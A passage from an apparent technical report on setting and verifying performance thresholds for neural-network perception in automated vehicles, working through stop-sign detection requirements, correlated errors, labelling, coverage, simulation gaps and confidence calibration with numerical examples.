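The arithmetic is simple, but each figure in it needs evidence. The figure of one in 10,000 depends on traffic and on the rest of the vehicle. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the network must miss no more than one sign in 5,000.

The 80 metres come from the requirement that the car must be able to stop comfortably. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a:

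stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

With one second to react and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 43 metres to stop from 30 mph, 71 metres from 40 mph and 106 metres from 50 mph. An 80-metre limit would therefore suit a car that never approaches a stop sign at much more than 40 mph. Hawkins also asks for the worst braking performance on a bad road surface, which would lower the permitted speed. Anyone who knows these assumptions can check the threshold.

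The 95% figure is much harder to check. Hawkins explains that it depends on the camera's frame rate and on how many detections the car's decision component needs before it acts, but he does not show how these factors lead to 95%.

Where no stop sign exists, he requires that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false signs. A camera taking ten frames a second could then still produce 360 false stop signs an hour. The car would have to filter them out, for example by checking its GPS position against a map or by waiting for three detections in a row. If the errors were independent, three false detections in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. The wording could also refer to the network's confidence value, and would then forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99%. A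 safety case has to specify which meaning it uses.

The limit of 1.2 metres helps the car match each sign to the right road. A car on a motorway might brake sharply if it placed a sign for the exit road beside its own lane. The tolerable error depends on how close together roads and signs are in the ODD, and Hawkins gives 1.2 metres as an example requirement.

The requirements also leave open how to count frames that software may reject as too dark or noisy before they reach the network. After a rejection, the car could switch to a safe state. If testers exclude these frames, a network could reach 95% even though the car detects no signs for long stretches. The car also stores detected objects in a database of limited size and sometimes merges or discards them, so it can lose a sign that the network detected correctly.

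### How missed frames add up to missed signs

Suppose the car has one second, or ten frames, to detect each sign. Five hundred signs then produce 5,000 frames, and a network that is right in 95% of them misses the sign in 250. Whether the car stops depends on how those 250 misses are spread over the signs.

If the errors are independent, the chance that the network misses a particular sign in all ten frames is:

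0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

The chance that the network misses even one of the 500 signs in every frame is then about 1 in 20 billion. But the same 250 missed frames could also come from 25 signs that the network misses every time. The car then misses one sign in 20, which is 25 times the invented limit of one in 500.

Real errors probably lie somewhere in between. A faded or overgrown sign stays that way as the car approaches, but it also grows larger in the image, which gives the network a better chance of detecting it. A simple way to model this is to keep the overall miss rate at 5% and vary the chance that one miss follows another.

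| Pattern of errors | Chance of missing a sign in all ten frames | Expected number of 500 signs missed completely |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 trillion | Practically none |
| Another miss follows half of all misses | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Another miss follows nine in ten misses | 1 in 52 | About 10 |
| All misses fall on particular signs | 1 in 20 | 25 |

As Hawkins words it, the 95% requirement could apply either to the average over all frames or to each sign separately. All four networks meet it on average. If it applies to each sign, a network tested on ten frames per sign can't miss any, since nine out of ten is only 90%. With 60 frames per sign, it can miss three.

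The grouping of errors also affects how much testing the team needs. Five thousand frames of 500 signs provide only 500 observations of whether the car misses a sign completely. If the network misses none of the 500 signs completely, the team can exclude a miss rate above 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To support the limit of 0.2%, the team needs about 1,500 different signs with no complete misses, and filming the same signs for longer doesn't help much.

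### Combining the requirements in one score

Hawkins next translates the three requirements on frames, false detections and position into a single one: the network's mean average precision in detecting stop signs must be at least 0.90. This score combines three measures:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all signs present

overlap = area shared by the predicted and true boxes / area covered by either

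A detection counts as correct if its overlap exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. As testers lower the confidence required to accept a detection, step by step, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is its mean over object classes or overlap limits.

Precision can never exceed 1, so average precision can never exceed the highest recall the network reaches. An average precision of 0.90 therefore guarantees a recall of at least 90%, but only at the loosest confidence setting. A network that finds 90 of 100 sign appearances with no false detections and never finds the other ten has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. A network that finds 95% of appearances can also fail, because if one in ten of its detections is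 false at every confidence setting, its average precision is about 0.86.

The overlap limit is also a poor substitute for 1.2 metres, because it allows only small sideways errors but very large errors in distance. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the overlap is exactly 0.5, which for a sign 75 centimetres wide is an error of 25 centimetres. A predicted box with half the area of the true one can also have an overlap of 0.5. A car that judged distance only by the size of that box would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres.

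Hawkins recognises that the team has to justify 0.90 against the original requirements. He asks it to calculate distances from the video images and show that any overlap too low to count as a correct detection also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case must also show the reverse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the detection count as wrong.

A single score also combines errors that the vehicle analysis treats separately. Betschinske and colleagues repeat the whole derivation, from benchmark to validation target, for each hazardous behaviour. A missed stop sign can lead to a collision at a junction, while a false detection can lead to a rear-end collision, and the probabilities and injuries differ. A network can raise its average precision by making fewer false detections while still missing just as many real signs. The team could use the score to compare candidate networks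 but keep separate limits for missed and false detections when deciding on release.

Choosing among candidate networks involves a similar judgement. Hawkins's team trains many versions of the network, discards those that fail the requirements and selects a Pareto optimal one, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Several models usually qualify, so someone has to decide how many false stops are as bad as one missed sign. Hawkins wants the reason for the choice recorded in a development log.

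### What a haze level of 0.5 means

The network also has to keep its score of 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and obstruction. People who had not developed the network assembled the verification data. The camera has particular trouble with fog. The team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images, and the selected model held 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

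This is a measurement, but it needs a conversion before it says anything about driving. Suppose that 0.5 means replacing half of every pixel's value with uniform grey. In real fog, the loss grows with distance. A standard approximation for the share of contrast that remains at distance d, when the visibility is V, is:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

A sign 80 metres away keeps half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, it keeps 9%, far below the contrast at which the model stopped meeting its requirement. On this assumption, the result would support driving in light fog but not in dense fog.

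Hawkins says the network should spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he compares the model with the 0.90 limit and gives no score for human drivers. The requirement lists fog levels from none to high but doesn't specify where 0.5 falls among them. If the model fails in fog that the ODD includes, the team can improve the model or ask the vehicle's engineers to restrict driving to lighter fog. A restriction works only if the car can recognise how thick the fog is.

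### Weighting errors by danger

Average precision counts every labelled object equally. Suppose two detectors are each shown 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are within 20 metres of the car. Detector A misses 100 distant pedestrians, while detector B misses 50 distant ones and 50 nearby ones. Both have a recall of 90%, but B misses half the people the car is most likely to hit. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the choice of test images can have a similar effect, because the average from a test set with too many large, unobstructed objects is an unreliable guide to performance on the road.

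Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, found in a driving simulator that the overlap between predicted and true boxes fell linearly as a pedestrian's distance increased. They proposed a first metric that accounts for distance. But distance alone doesn't determine how much danger a pedestrian is in, since one 20 metres ahead of a fast car is in more danger than one 20 metres behind it.

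Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, therefore add the time to a possible collision. They calculate every position that the car and the pedestrian could reach as time passes, however unlikely. The earliest moment at which the two areas overlap is the worst-case time to collision, t. With d for the pedestrian's distance, and limits t_max and d_max beyond which a pedestrian no longer counts, the criticality κ is:

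κ_time = 1 − (t / t_max)²

κ_distance = 1 − (d / d_max)²

κ = (2·κ_time + κ_distance) / 3

With limits of 5 seconds and 50 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away whom the car could reach in one second scores 0.96, and one 40 metres away whom it could reach in four seconds scores 0.36. Lyssenko and colleagues include distance because their earlier method rated even a pedestrian right beside a slow car as uncritical, since such a car can reach so little ground. They give time double weight because it accounts for movement.

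The weights can change which pedestrian counts as more important. Someone 5 metres from a crawling car, with no possible collision within five seconds, scores 0.33, slightly less than the 0.36 for the person 40 metres away. With equal weights, the nearer person would score 0.50 and the farther one would still score 0.36. The accident statistics behind the acceptance criterion don't show whether time should count double, so the safety case has to justify this judgement too.

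Lyssenko and colleagues use the same scores in training to increase the penalty for errors on critical pedestrians. They report that two detectors then missed fewer of these pedestrians without getting worse on the others. A manufacturer that adopts this method should also test with different pedestrian weights, because a test that uses the training weights can't show whether they are wrong.

Other metrics apply the same idea. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights recall and precision by each object's criticality. *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of the collision that a missed object could cause, using a model built from records of real pedestrian accidents. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses image segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a category, to sort errors by type instead of averaging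 them together.

Weighting doesn't always change how detectors rank. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector that did best on standard metrics on a public driving dataset also beat a rival on the safety score, by a clearer margin. The same paper reports that a rural scene with only two objects scored much better on safety than on standard metrics, while fast scenes drew heavy penalties for missed objects. This is a reasonable way to describe danger, but it makes a fixed pass mark easier to reach with quiet scenes. A threshold for such a score must also specify the mix of scenes.

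A weighted score would connect directly to the acceptance criterion if each weight were the probability that missing that object leads to harm. The team could then add up the weights of all missed objects over M miles:

expected harm per mile = (1/M) · Σ P(harm if object i is missed)

Criticality scores such as κ are not probabilities of this kind. A pedestrian with a score of 0.96 isn't necessarily 2.7 times as likely to be hit as one with 0.36. A team can use these scores to find dangerous errors and compare networks, but there is no known way to convert a weighted recall of, say, 95% into a number of accidents.

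### Counting misses in a row

For the sum above, the team must also count each encounter once, since ten missed frames of one pedestrian are not ten separate chances of an accident. Abrecht and colleagues describe *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) as testing a detector on relevant encounters with pedestrians and evaluating how unstable its predictions are from frame to frame. The paper compares the detector's output with the worst-case threat at that moment.

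The car's stopping distance determines how many frames in a row the network can miss the stop sign. A car at 30 mph needs 43 of its 80 metres to stop, which leaves 37 metres, or about 2.7 seconds. At ten frames a second, the network can miss the first 27 frames and the car can still stop comfortably. At 40 mph, only 9 metres are left, so the network can miss fewer than five frames. If the decision component waits for three detections, the allowance shrinks further.

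The team could then replace "95% of frames" with a requirement such as "the network may detect the sign too late to stop comfortably on at most one approach in 500". This threshold follows from the vehicle's limit and its braking, and testers can count failures directly. It would reject the network that misses one sign in 20 entirely, but accept one that misses scattered frames and always detects the sign in time. The team would need recordings of complete approaches at realistic speeds, while many image datasets contain only separate pictures. The team would also still have to limit false detections.

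*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes capability graphs, which engineers use to break down a vehicle's safety requirements and assign them, with measures, to individual functions. A graph could show that the stop-sign limit depends on the detector, the tracker and the brakes, but engineers still have to decide how to divide the permitted failure rate among them. If they divide the one in 500 equally, the detector's limit becomes one in 1,500, and the team needs to test the detector on about 4,500 signs without a miss to support that limit.

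At the vehicle level, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for shortening the road test and found that every one had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving. For the network, the weakest step in setting the threshold is estimating the probability that a late or missed detection ends in harm. The manufacturer can use simulation and road data, but the estimate changes whenever the traffic, the ODD or the rest of the vehicle does, and the threshold has to be updated to match.

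## Judging mitigations that rest on data and testing

Once the team has a threshold, such as late detection on at most one approach in 500, it has to judge how much each mitigation helps the network meet that threshold. A reviewer can grade any mitigation by asking four questions. Can an outsider check that the team applied it? Does its effect have a valid measure? Does that measure have an agreed threshold? Is the measure linked to harm on the road?

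The answers can differ widely for a single mitigation. A manufacturer can prove from its logs that it drove a million test kilometres and still not know how many signs the network missed.

| Mitigation | Can an outsider check it? | Valid measure of effect | Agreed threshold | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating training and test data | Yes, from file records | Overlap between the sets | No overlap | Indirect: it makes other results believable |
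| Labelling rules | Yes, by relabelling a sample | Rate of wrong labels | None, but the required miss rate implies one | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Data collection plan | Yes, against the plan's own list | Share of listed conditions in the data | None | Weak |
| Targeted tests | Yes | Failures in the chosen cases | Set for each project | Only if the team knows how often the cases occur |
| Simulated data | Yes | Disputed | None | Weak |
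| Random field driving | Yes, from logs | Misses per sign, if someone finds them | Set by the manufacturer | Closest |

### Keeping the test data separate

Separation is the easiest of these to audit. It involves keeping the frames of each video in the same set, and Willers and colleagues also recommend recording the test data on different days and in different places from the training data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes that assigns each city to only one set. An auditor who knows when and where each image was recorded, and which set it belongs to, can search for overlaps with a simple program.

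A random split of the images can fail completely. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing but doesn't describe how he picks them. Suppose a dataset contains 30 frames of each sign, and a program picks 20% of all frames at random. The chance that it picks none of a given sign's frames is:

0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If almost every traffic sign appears in both the training and test sets, a network that has merely memorised the signs will score well. The team can avoid this by splitting the data by sign, or better still by town.

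Reuse of the test data is harder to spot. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that each miss 5% of signs, and tests them all on the same 1,000 signs. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest network will miss about 34 signs instead of 50. A team that selects this network will report a miss rate of 3.4%, although its true rate is still 5%. Real networks trained on the same data make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Abrecht and colleagues cite research suggesting that a reused test set may still identify the best network, even though that network's score has become unreliable.

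The independent verification data in Hawkins's example protect against this only the first time they are used. If the network fails and the developers retrain it after seeing the result, its next result on the same images is not independent. Hawkins expects many such rounds in a real project, so the manufacturer needs fresh verification data for each round, or several sealed sets and a log of every use.

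### How wrong labels hide a small miss rate

Labelling rules are also easy to audit. Hawkins requires each box to contain the whole sign even when something covers part of it. He trains the staff who draw the boxes and checks random samples of their work, but he doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. An auditor can have other people relabel a random sample. If they recheck 3,000 labels and find no errors, the zero-event rule supports a claim that fewer than 0.1% are wrong.

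The required accuracy depends on the miss rate that the test has to confirm. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of stop signs, and a test set contains 10,000 stop-sign labels. One per cent of the labels are wrong because they mark something else, such as a no-entry sign. The network correctly reports no stop sign in these 100 places, but the test counts each one as a miss:

measured misses = 100 + (0.1% × 9,900) ≈ 110

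The measured miss rate is 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. The team can correct this by rechecking only the 110 places where the network and the labels disagree, which leaves about ten real misses among 9,900 signs.

Missing labels are more dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 real stop signs and the annotators overlook 100 of them. People tend to overlook signs that are faded, distant or half hidden, and the network may well have trouble with the same ones. If the network misses ten signs and all ten are unlabelled, the test shows a perfect score. Rechecking cases where the labels and the network's output differ won't help, because neither includes the missed signs.

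A second group of annotators, or a map of all the signs, could reveal signs missing from the labels. If two annotators each overlook 1% of signs and their errors are unrelated, both will overlook only one sign in 10,000, but a sign that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other. The labelling threshold therefore has to apply to the error rate that remains after such checks, which has to be well below the miss rate being assessed.

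Abrecht and colleagues consider perfect labels unattainable, partly because people write the labelling rules. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to label a sign that is nine-tenths hidden.

### What 52,000 images can cover

In Hawkins's example, the data collection plan calls for every viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three:

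4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Some of these combinations may never occur, so 1,728 is an upper limit. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 per class. Even if every image of a stop sign showed a different combination, more than 500 of the 1,728 would be missing. The images are also spread unevenly, and Hawkins found too few with heavy rain, so he added synthetic ones.

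One image per combination would also give very little evidence of performance. To support a detection rate of 95% at 95% confidence, the team needs to test 59 different signs per combination without a miss. That makes about 102,000 stop signs for all 1,728 combinations. Adding one more feature with four levels, such as dirt on the camera, raises the number to more than 400,000.

An auditor can count how many of the listed combinations the dataset contains, but can't check in a similar way whether the list is complete. Abrecht and colleagues expect a gap between the data and the ODD to remain however much data the team collects. Better metrics don't remove this difficulty. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, but any answer depends on someone having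 named those aspects.

Hawkins's data show how a dataset can pass a check and still have a gap. The vehicle is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. One requirement is that every sign in the data must also exist in the UK. The team meets it by removing the signs that don't, but this cannot supply British signs that German roads lack. The team also used a different camera from the vehicle's, which Hawkins accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. That may well be reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which camera properties affect the network.

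### Pairwise coverage and hand-picked cases

When there are too many combinations to test, teams usually turn to pairwise coverage. They choose tests so that every level of each feature occurs at least once with every level of every other feature. For example, high fog must appear with minor damage and also with darkness, but one image can cover both pairs. The six features produce 183 such pairs. Each image covers 15, and about 20 well-chosen images cover them all.

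Pairwise coverage is a form of combinatorial testing, which Wotawa (2022) presents as a way to find critical driving scenarios. The argument for testing pairs is that many software faults appear under just one or two unusual conditions. A team that tests every pair of conditions will find most of these faults with relatively few tests.

But Hawkins's own example of a difficult case combines fog, an obscured sign and low light. A pairwise set could include every pair of these conditions without ever including all three together. The six features produce 847 combinations of three levels, and one image covers 20 of them, so twenty images can cover at most 400, less than half.

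Testing only one example of each pair is also harder to justify for networks. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that dividing inputs into groups assumes similar behaviour within each group. A network may recognise one foggy, damaged sign and miss another that looks much the same to a person. Pairwise coverage is a good way to search for failures, but it can't show how often they occur.

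Targeted tests add cases that experts already consider difficult. Willers and colleagues mention a catalogue of known hazards for computer vision, derived from a standard safety method for finding malfunctions. An auditor can check whether the team tested every entry and how the network did. To connect the results to the road, the team also needs to know how common each condition is:

overall miss rate = Σ P(condition) × P(miss in that condition)

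Suppose 1% of stop signs appear in fog and the network misses 10% of those. Fog alone then adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, half of the 0.2% allowed in the earlier stop-sign calculation. The team can estimate the share of signs in fog from random driving and the miss rate in fog from targeted tests. This lets it include many rare cases without distorting the average miss rate.

Targeted tests can also lose their value when the software changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a recorded situation in which one version of a driving system changes lanes too close to another car. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording no longer tests lane changes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares test methods by effectiveness and validity and finds that many do not meet both requirements. A list of passed tests therefore needs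 an explanation of why each test could have exposed a fault in the current version.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The team can't list the conditions it hasn't seen, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the standard method to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Suppose a team records 20 stop signs on 20 separate trips. Ten are in clear weather, five in rain and two at dusk, and there is one each in fog, snow and low sun. The Good-Turing estimate is:

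unseen share ≈ conditions seen exactly once / number of observations = 3/20 = 15%

This works because each observation can stand in for the next one the team might make. For three of the 20 observations, the condition doesn't appear among the other 19, so it would have been new to a team that had only those. About 15% of future signs should therefore appear in conditions that the team hasn't recorded, though this figure is rough because there are so few observations.

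Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the unseen share to split a network's accuracy into two parts. In terms of missed signs, with B for the unseen share:

overall miss rate = (1 − B) × miss rate in known conditions + B × miss rate in new conditions

Suppose a larger sample of 1,000 signs includes 40 conditions seen only once, so that B is 4%. If the network misses 0.1% of signs in known conditions and 5% in new ones, its overall miss rate is about 0.3%. That exceeds the limit of 0.2%, even though the miss rate in the conditions the team has tested is half that limit. The 5% is a guess, since the team can't test the network in conditions it hasn't found.

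The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. Pal and colleagues divided 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors into 78 states, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of the data in poorly represented states rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of expected use fell into states with fewer than five examples. Conversely, a car manufacturer could lower its unseen share by merging light and dense fog into one category, so it should fix and justify the categories before it collects the data.

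Hauer and colleagues ask a different question: how many observations does a team need before it can rule out a missing type of scenario? They adapt the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random stickers someone must buy to complete an album. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability p to the known ones and simulate how long it takes to see every type at least once. If the undiscovered type is much rarer than the others, the wait for it determines the answer. To have a 99% chance of seeing it in S observations:

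(1 − p)^S = 0.01

S ≈ 4.6/p

The formula requires about 46,000 observations for a type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios. The simulation of Hauer and colleagues gives 46,561 in an invented motorway example with 45 known types. A team with 50,000 observations can therefore stop looking for types that common, but it needs about half a million for types ten times rarer.

Hauer and colleagues call such a list complete with 99% probability, which claims too much. The calculation shows only that a type this common would have had a 99% chance of appearing. Many rarer types can also add up. If 1,000 further types each occur once in a million scenarios, together they make up 0.1% of driving, although each is far below the limit of one in 10,000. The calculation therefore works best alongside the Good-Turing estimate, which would recover this total: about 48 of the 1,000 types would appear exactly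 once in 50,000 observations, and 48/50,000 ≈ 0.1%.

Both methods assume that observations are independent, which is rarely true of road data. If the car had passed 30 stop signs on the single foggy trip and the team had counted each one, fog would no longer be a condition seen once, and the estimated unseen share would fall even though the team had met fog on only one day. Counting each condition once per trip reduces this error.

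Both methods also assume that the team collects data where the cars will drive, and that the roads don't change. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. They leave the choice of p open. A manufacturer could derive it from the accepted rate of harm, but a very rare scenario that usually kills someone may need a far smaller p than a common nuisance.

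### How well simulation predicts real failures

Simulation lets teams fill gaps in data and testing without waiting for rare conditions to occur. They can add fog or rain to real images, generate whole scenes, or let a car's software drive through a virtual town. An auditor can check all of this, but it is harder to establish whether a network that fails in the simulator also fails on the road, and vice versa.

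Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators create false confidence when they are easier than reality and false alarms when they have unrealistic flaws. Some of the studies found that failures in simulation recurred only partly on a physical vehicle, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system. Of the 235 studies, 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, used more than one kind of measure, such as perception accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even using several kinds of measure doesn't show which differences between simulation and reality change a test's verdict.

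Simulated and real results can agree in most scenes even when the simulator misses many real failures. Suppose a network fails in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of their simulated copies, but only ten scenes are in both groups. The results agree in 98% of scenes, yet the simulator reproduces only half of the real failures. A simulator in which the network never failed would reproduce none of them and still agree in 98% of scenes. The team should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality.

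Recent studies of perception give reason for caution. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.44 to 0.61 between results on a real dataset of objects on the road and results on four versions with generated objects. Even at 0.61, one set of results accounts for little more than a third of the variation in the other.

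Even when a network gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy, it can reach that output in different ways. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared real street scenes with synthetic copies from ten image generators. The study tested three fixed networks that predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane markings. For each image, the researchers searched for a small pixel change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show which parts of the image were decisive.

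Similarity between the real and synthetic images, or between the network's outputs on them, gave little indication of whether the network relied on the same parts of the scene in both. A network might follow the lane markings in the real image and an oddity in the sky in the synthetic one, yet produce the same steering angle. Its simulation results would then be poor evidence of how it would steer on roads with faded markings. The study covers only one set of matched scenes, and the search for decisive pixels is imprecise. Safaei and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic, so a team can use it to reject a simulator but not to approve one.

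Editing real images is a more modest approach, because most of the scene stays real. Hawkins uses mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and he checks random samples of the results. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found that 88% of failed fog edits looked unrealistic but kept the content of the scene, while 28% of failed snow edits changed the content. If an edit erases a stop sign but its label remains, the test wrongly records a miss. The team therefore has to check edited images for wrong labels as well as for realism.

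Other evidence comes from training, so it bears on testing only indirectly. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examined detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Detectors trained only on data from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, did poorly on real recordings and improved almost in step with the share of real data in training. The simulated data evidently lacked something that affects a network's performance.

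None of these results lets a team convert a miss rate in simulation into a miss rate on the road. Simulation is most useful for finding weaknesses, which the team can then try to reproduce with real signs on a test track. A simulation result that shows no weaknesses deserves much less weight, unless the team has shown that the simulator reproduces most known real failures for the same network and conditions.

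### What random driving adds

Willers and colleagues argue that a team can discover unknown problems only by chance, so it needs to record ordinary driving at random within the ODD. These data also come closest to the acceptance criterion because they contain dangerous situations in their natural proportions.

The distance needed to test the network's threshold can be short. Supporting the limit of one miss in 500 takes 1,500 signs, which a car passes in 3,000 miles at the assumed 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles. But if 1% of signs appear in fog, only 15 of the 1,500 are foggy, and a clean record on 15 signs can rule out only a miss rate above about 18%. The average miss rate would look good even if the network missed one foggy sign in ten.

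Kalra and Paddock's calculation showed that the distance is impractical for the whole vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, which suggests about as much road testing for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. The driver has to supervise a level 2 system at all times, whereas a level 3 system drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. Manufacturers could meet such a target, but the suggestion doesn't show that the distance is enough for a car whose driver has stopped watching the road.

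Random driving also leaves a missed sign uncounted unless someone notices the miss. When a car passes a stop sign without detecting it, the recording shows nothing unusual, and at an empty junction no incident follows. To find the miss, the team has to compare the recording with a map, another sensor or new labels, and it will still not count a sign that is missing from all of these.

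## Judging mitigations that change the network or watch it while driving

A missed stop sign usually leaves no trace in a recording, so the car needs a way to detect or prevent the error while driving. The network can report a reliable confidence with its output, a monitor can warn when the network is likely to fail, and another sensor can detect what the camera missed. Developers can also train the network to be harder to mislead. The four questions for grading data and testing apply to these measures too. However, most of the evidence for these measures comes from conditions where the network works, even though they are needed most when it fails.

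### What a confidence of 0.9 is worth

A network is well calibrated if its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of the predictions:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Fifty have a confidence of 0.6, and 80% of them are right. The other fifty have a confidence of 0.9, and 70% are right. If testers put all 100 in one bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and 75 predictions are right, so the error is 0. With a bin for each group, it is:

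0.5 × |0.6 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.20

A manufacturer could report either figure for the same network. Using as many bins as possible doesn't solve the problem. If a perfectly calibrated network makes predictions with confidences close to 0.9, and each gets its own bin, nine in ten bins have a gap of about 0.1 and the rest have a gap of about 0.9. The measured error is then about 0.18, although the true error is zero. A safety case therefore has to specify the bins before the test, with enough predictions in each.

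Engineers can correct confidence values after training without changing which objects the network detects. Isotonic regression, a common method, uses separate labelled data to replace each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, but it cannot reverse the order of two confidences. In the example, matching the observed accuracy would mean changing 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.7, which reverses their order. The best correction the method allows is to give all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.75. The calibration error falls to zero, but the car can no longer use confidence to tell which predictions are more likely to be right. A team should therefore also report how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

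In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured calibration with 25 bins on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest, then repeated the test on copies of the data with ten kinds of artificial corruption.

| Correction | Camera, normal data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, normal data | Lidar, corrupted data |
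|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Isotonic regression for each object class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar input | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The correction lowers the error in every column, but the remaining error is more than twice as large on corrupted data. The adjustment in the last row compares the detector's internal features with those of correct detections in training. It helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it lowered the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

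### Why doubt is hard to estimate

Calibration corrects a confidence value that the network already produces. Other methods try to estimate how uncertain the network should be. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data, such as motion blur, from uncertainty in the model, which may have learned too little about an object. An ensemble estimates model uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. In both methods, disagreement between the outputs indicates uncertainty.

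Neither the ensemble nor dropout improved calibration in the nuScenes test. The camera detector's calibration error was 9.1% with six networks and 9.5% with six dropout runs, compared with 8.6% for the uncorrected detector. The ensemble also lowered the mean average precision from 38% to 33%. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that merges the separate outputs, because it often combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Better merging might change the result, so the test doesn't rule out ensembles.

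Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. For example, all six may classify the rider of an electric scooter as a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network's uncertainty estimates generalise no better than its other outputs. Willers and colleagues cite a mathematical result from 2019 that a common type of network can produce arbitrarily high confidence for inputs far from its training data.

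Calibration error also usually ignores missed objects. Suppose a scene contains 100 pedestrians, and the network draws 50 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct. Its calibration error is zero, although it has missed 55 people. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises a critique by Kuzucu and colleagues that lists this among the structural flaws in the usual evaluation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a measure that includes missed objects, but it has several adjustable settings, so a manufacturer has more choices to justify.

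### Deriving a confidence threshold from the cost of errors

A team can set a more useful requirement by starting from the decision that the confidence controls. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a rule for deciding which detections to keep. Let λ be the number of false alarms the team would accept to avoid one missed object, and p the probability that a detected object is real. Discarding the detection has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should keep it if:

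λp ≥ 1 − p

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If the team would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss, the car keeps every detection that the network gives at least a 1% probability of being real. If the network reports 0.5% for detections that are real 4% of the time, the car discards them all, although the calibration error is only 3.5 percentage points. An average error of 3 percentage points is little reassurance when the decision depends on a confidence near 1%. The requirement should limit the error close to the cut-off, separately for each object class and driving condition.

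Taylor and colleagues have planned the evaluation of this rule but already tested another way to choose the cut-off, called conformal risk control. It takes n labelled images and finds the highest confidence cut-off that satisfies:

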